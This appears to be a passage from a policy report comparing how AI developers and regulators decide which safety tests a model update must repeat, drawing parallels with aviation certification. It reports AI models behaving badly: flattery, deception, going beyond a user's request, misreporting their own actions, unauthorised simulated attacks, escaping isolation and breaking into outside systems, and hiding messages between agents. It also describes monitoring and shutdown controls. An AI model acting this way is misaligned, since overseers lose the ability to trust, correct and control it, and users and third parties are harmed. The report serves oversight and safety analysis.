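| EU guidelines, same update by another company | Probably not, since 10% is below a third | Probably nothing as a model provider |
| EU Code of Practice | Very probably a significant update | Carry out a full assessment, reusing earlier work that is still appropriate |
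| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Probably, if the system is high-risk and nobody planned the change | Complete a new conformity assessment |
| California | Probably, but the developer's own criteria decide | Publish a new transparency report |
| New York | Probably the same as California, if the wording matches | Probably publish similar information |
| FDA, if the model is part of a medical device | Almost certainly outside any approved plan | Apply to the FDA again before selling the changed device |

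The outcome in Europe depends heavily on who makes the change. The original developer has to consider what the model might do with a computer, because its duty to assess systemic risk continues. Another company could make the same change without becoming a provider, and the original developer might not know about it. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that computer control had changed the model's capabilities significantly. But a company that had used 10 per cent of the original training compute would have good reason to expect not to be treated as a provider.

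It is also unclear whether the chat assistant is high-risk. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, explains that the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft applies the same principle to systems that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose. On that reading, an assistant that can open a folder of job applications and rank them might be high-risk. If the developer had been selling it before December 2027, it would be exempt until a significant design change, and adding computer control in 2028 would probably be one.

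Under the Code, the two parts of the update call for different tests. Computer control gives the model new ways to cause harm, such as breaking into other machines, that the developer could not have tested properly before adding it. The further training could change almost anything about the model, including the information it can give about dangerous chemicals and how reliably it refuses to help with them. The developer might be able to reuse its general analysis of how such harms come about, but would struggle to justify reusing old test scores.

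### Whether compute measures novelty

Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and regulators can check it without determining what the model can do. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it may consider benchmarks in future.

Compute is probably a worse measure of how new a version is than weight or thrust. Weight is a property of the finished aircraft and directly affects the loads on the wing and the distance needed to stop, while compute measures the effort that went into a model. An update that trains a model on more documents like those it has already seen might hardly change its behaviour, yet use as much compute as one that teaches it to carry out long tasks without supervision. As training methods improve, the same change also takes less compute, so a test based on a fixed fraction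 will catch fewer important modifications over time.

Some changes use no training compute. In the hypothetical update, computer control probably creates most of the new danger, but if the developer added it without further training, the compute figure would be zero. Removing a filter would also add nothing to the figure. Distillation can produce a capable model with little compute, and the Commission's method does not count the compute used to train the larger parent model towards the smaller one's total.

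In the hypothetical, the extra 10 per cent amounts to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the amount at which the EU presumes that an entire model poses systemic risk. This also shows a problem with using fractions, which treat large and small models alike even though a 10 per cent change to a very powerful model may not be as safe as a 10 per cent change to a weak one.

Compute is therefore more useful for identifying which developers a regulator should watch than for deciding which updates need testing. A better criterion for updates would consider several kinds of change together, as the aviation committee's test does. CERRE's four layers would be a reasonable starting point, since compute reflects only changes to the model itself. Regulators could also require new tests whenever a developer gives a model a new way to act on the world, however little training was involved. Developers might object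 that they add tools constantly and that most are harmless, so regulators could exempt narrow tools, such as a calculator, and keep the requirement for tools that let a model run programs, spend money or operate other people's machines.

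## How AI developers decide which safety tests a new version must repeat

The laws on AI models mostly leave developers to decide which tests to repeat after a change, and the largest developers publish frameworks that explain how they decide. These frameworks mostly reserve the fullest assessment for models considerably more capable than earlier ones. But in several of the best-documented failures since 2025, an update made a model behave worse without giving it important new abilities.

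### What triggers a full assessment

The first AI safety frameworks used increases in effective compute to decide when to repeat tests. This measure counts improvements in training methods as well as added computation. In 2023 OpenAI planned to retest its models after every twofold increase, while Anthropic chose a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind later chose a sixfold one. The companies were looking for much the same dangers, so their different thresholds suggest that nobody knew how large an increase was safe to leave untested.

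Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits for repeating tests, because a developer can improve a finished model with further training that uses little compute. Anthropic extended its original limit of three months to six in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Fixed deadlines can lead to rushed tests, but a company that misses its own deadline also has an obvious interest in a looser one.

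*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists concrete timelines for testing among the features that developers' policies share. It has become less common for policies to require tests at a fixed amount of computing power. Anthropic's current policy has no such trigger, and in 2025 Google DeepMind planned to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any that showed an exceptional improvement over earlier ones. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules.

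| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | A risk report on all its public models every three to six months | A decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models |
| Trigger for an earlier review | It releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed | It has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds |
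| What a version can inherit | One analysis can cover several similar models if Anthropic justifies the grouping | No update if capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" |
| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |

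A release that doesn't trigger a full safety reassessment still gets some testing. OpenAI runs a set of automated evaluations on every covered model before release, and Anthropic publishes system cards with its new models. The frameworks set out when a company must also reconsider its whole argument that a model is safe enough.

Each company decides what "significantly" and "materially" mean. Anthropic's early trigger depends only on capability for public models, but on risk for models it uses internally. A public model that was more deceptive than its predecessor but no more capable would therefore not require an early analysis, although Anthropic should discover the problem when it prepares the system card or the next regular report. OpenAI's trigger is broader, since its examples include serious incidents and new integrations that increase risk, but it applies only to models covered by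 the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI's exemption for models about to be replaced is reasonable if the successor arrives. But in September 2026, OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month and then cancelled it. If the six-month decision on an older model had been due that September, OpenAI could have skipped the update because of the planned release.

### Who approves the result

Neither company needs a regulator's approval to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust asks for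 one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and its public version omits important information.

Staffing also affects the quality of the evidence these decision-makers see. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, use by the company's own staff and public release, and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. For the most capable models, it also brings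 in outside testers.

These checks come earlier and more often than a single test before launch would. But everyone who approves the result works for the developer or helps govern it. Boeing's authorized representatives had a similar conflict of interest, though the FAA could reverse their findings before the aircraft flew.

### Full system cards and addenda

The original release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, gives an idea of what full testing involves. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports working with more than 100 external red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had access to versions of the model for several months before launch.

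For a smaller release, OpenAI may publish an addendum to an earlier system card. Its addendum for GPT-5.1, in November 2025, gave new results on standard safety tests and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards. It also included tests on mental health and emotional reliance, which were not in OpenAI's standard set when it launched GPT-5.

An addendum can miss new problems because standard tests mostly look for ones the developer already knows about. Red teamers who spend months with a model can investigate odd behavior that no one thought to measure with an automated test. If a developer published several addenda in a row, the safety assessment of the last version might depend on open-ended testing of an earlier model that behaved quite differently.

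AI companies sometimes publish no system card for a new model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025 without one, and a spokesperson explained that it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI announced a revised safety framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to publish its reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model launch. GPT-4.1 may well have added little danger, since it was not OpenAI's most capable model. But outsiders had no system card with which to check this, and the decision not to publish one depended on OpenAI's own classification of the model.

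### Affected areas

An aircraft manufacturer can often show that a change to the engines leaves the seats unaffected. Nobody can divide a language model this way, because further training may adjust many of the weights the model uses for everything else. An update meant to change one kind of behaviour can therefore alter others.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and users soon found that ChatGPT praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

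In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately, but together they may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The investigators of the 737 MAX criticised Boeing for considering changes separately in much the same way.

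OpenAI had tested the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead with the release, which it later admitted was the wrong decision. Its release process had no specific test for flattery, so more of the same automated tests would not have detected the problem.

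The present frameworks might not have worked much better. OpenAI's 2026 framework focuses on severe harm, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A flattering chatbot could seriously harm vulnerable people without coming near either figure, so OpenAI would still have to catch the problem in its ordinary release tests.

Experiments have also produced unexpected changes. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave almost none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a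 legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user and applied it elsewhere.

The researchers used unusually bad training data and chose questions likely to reveal the problem, so the result does not show that a typical update will make a model hostile. But an engineer asked which areas training on code would affect would probably have listed programming and security, and perhaps nothing else.

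It would therefore make sense to treat a change to the weights as affecting the whole product until the developer shows otherwise, as members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed for aircraft. The developer could still reuse some work besides its general analysis of the dangers. For example, a test of the model's maximum capabilities may remain valid after a change to its instructions. Results on honesty or refusals are much harder to carry over, since changes to either the weights or the instructions can alter them.

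A change can also lie outside the model. On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the chatbot, not the underlying language model. The code was live for 16 hours and made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts by users. If xAI was right, repeating every test of the model alone would not have revealed the problem. xAI needed to test the complete product, with its new instructions and realistic posts to reply to.

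A component can also become dangerous without being changed. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the models reached the internet through an internal service for distributing software packages, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages by writing files to it. The service was now accessible to models that could use it in ways its administrators had not intended. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors similarly became more dangerous when Boeing let MCAS act on their readings.

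### The point of comparison

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and rejected it, confirming on September 28, 2026, that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. It performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

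Comparing the new version with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was useful because it revealed a decline, but GPT-6 Astra had problems of its own. The day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the attacks included creating fake identities to deceive software developers and sending malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. The head of the institute's alignment testing team still found them concerning, because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

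In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating indicates how much damage the model could do but not how often it would exceed its instructions, so the developer has to measure both.

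A later version that matched GPT-6 Astra would pass a comparison with it even if both were worse than older models. Small declines could also add up over several releases, as moderate changes do when regulators compare each aircraft only with the previous model.

Anthropic has partly avoided this. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.5 thus served as a fixed reference, much like the reference type design that aviation authorities want.

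Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic compares a new public model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, so the reference changes only when it publishes a new analysis. If it released two modest upgrades without one, it would have to compare the third with the last analysed model and count all the improvement since then. This is a good rule for capabilities, and it would be better still if Anthropic also applied it to behaviour, so that a model's honesty or obedience could not decline gradually between full assessments.

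OpenAI said it would keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for future versions of GPT-6. This may be sensible, since later training greatly affects how a model behaves, and discarding the base would waste an expensive training run. But a successor that passes will share most of its early training with a version that failed. OpenAI should therefore test the successor against both the failed version and the last released one, and look for the same faults under conditions it did not use while correcting them.

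### How developers label new functions

A model's version number is a poor guide to how much testing it received. GPT-6.1 sounds like a minor release, yet OpenAI tested it closely enough to cancel it. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o had no new number, and OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle. That expectation affected how the company communicated the update and may also have made the testers' doubts seem less important.

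Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as part of speed trim to avoid scrutiny, but there is no evidence that OpenAI chose these names for that reason. Developers often have an incentive to present a model as new, since a new name attracts publicity. But the classification "frontier model" can affect how much scrutiny a model gets, as the label for an aircraft change can, because a model outside the category may get no public report.

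The labels also don't cover some new functions. A developer may connect an existing model to a company's files or let it send messages, and call the result a product feature. Under OpenAI's framework, an integration that materially increases risk is a reason to update the model's report. Anthropic's framework would require an early analysis of a public model only if the company decided that the integration made the model significantly more capable.

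OpenAI requires new tests before a model moves from isolated research to everyday use by its own staff, even if the weights are the same. The move may give the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, which OpenAI considers a large change in risk. Some of these tests replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. This approach would also suit customers' systems, where a developer could repeat the tests whenever a model gained the ability to take new kinds of action.

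### What customers learn about a replacement

A pilot moving to a new variant must at least study the differences the manufacturer has disclosed, but users of an AI model may not know that anything has changed. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and that its release notes had not given enough information. By its own count, it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launch, all under the same name.

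Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can often choose a dated version that stays the same until OpenAI retires it, so they can run their own tests before switching. But ChatGPT users generally get the new version when OpenAI releases it.

Chatbot users need to know about changes that affect how far they can rely on the model, but most do not need a training course, and few would read a long technical report after every update. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, users of its predecessor would have had good reason to check its work more carefully, because it was worse at reporting its own actions. A developer could run the same behavioural tests on both versions and publish the largest differences in a short table. Unlike pilots' differences tables, this one would have to include unintended changes.

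### Evidence of commercial pressure

Competition gives developers reasons to test quickly, and some account for it in their policies. Fortune (2025) quoted a passage in which OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder adds that OpenAI would do this only if the overall risk did not increase. It also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

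Anthropic changed its policy for a related reason. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the 2026 version, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will continue and set the pace. The argument may be right, but it also means a competitor's behaviour can now affect what Anthropic does about its own risks.

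In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI gave more weight to positive reactions from users in a trial than to the doubts of some expert testers. Flattery can make a model popular, and popularity is commercially valuable. The decision does not prove that anyone knowingly put revenue ahead of safety, since a developer also has good reasons to care whether people find a model helpful.

However, OpenAI has made expensive decisions to cancel or pause work on its models. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual event for software developers, and Jackson reports that some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models. In August 2026 the company had also paused an important part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that governments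 should make such decisions, because a company's rivals may not be as careful.

Congressional investigators obtained Boeing's internal messages and the terms of its contract with Southwest, but there is much less evidence about AI developers. There is strong evidence that competition influences the developers' frameworks, but little evidence of how it affected particular test results.

### The developers' case for lighter testing

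AI developers have better reasons than aircraft manufacturers for not repeating every test. They release new versions far more often. If every update needed several months with more than 100 outside testers, as the original GPT-4o did, a developer could make only a few a year, and users would wait longer for corrections to dangerous behaviour. For a similar reason, the aviation committee wanted to exempt safety improvements from the test for a new type certificate. Anthropic's experience with three-month deadlines also suggests that assessing models more often can make the assessments worse.

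Automated tests are comparatively cheap, so a developer can run thousands of them on every version. They work well for common problems that someone has already defined, but even thousands of tests can miss rare ones. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 similar conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and the developer would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. At the same rate, a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. These estimates hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the grader recognises the problem, and neither was true of flattery in April 2025.

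Developers can also withdraw a bad update quickly, although they cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days, while airlines will have until October 2029 to fit the required alerting improvements to existing MAX aircraft. Quick withdrawal is a good reason to accept lighter tests for faults that do limited harm and that users will notice, but not if a single answer could help someone make a biological weapon, or if the model can break into other systems before anyone reacts.

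Even inside the company running a model, stopping it can take longer than detecting a problem. On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That would remove most of the delay after someone decides to stop a model, but a person still has to make that decision.

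Monitoring also takes computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much as the activity it monitored. A developer that relies on monitoring to justify fewer tests before release should show that the monitoring covers the new version's likely faults and that staff will act on the warnings in time.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI hopes that this documentation will eventually match the safety cases used in other industries, but accepts that it will be hard to make it as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. If so, the case for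 reusing old test results is weakest for the most capable models. Testing at release would also be too late for some of them, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the July escape.
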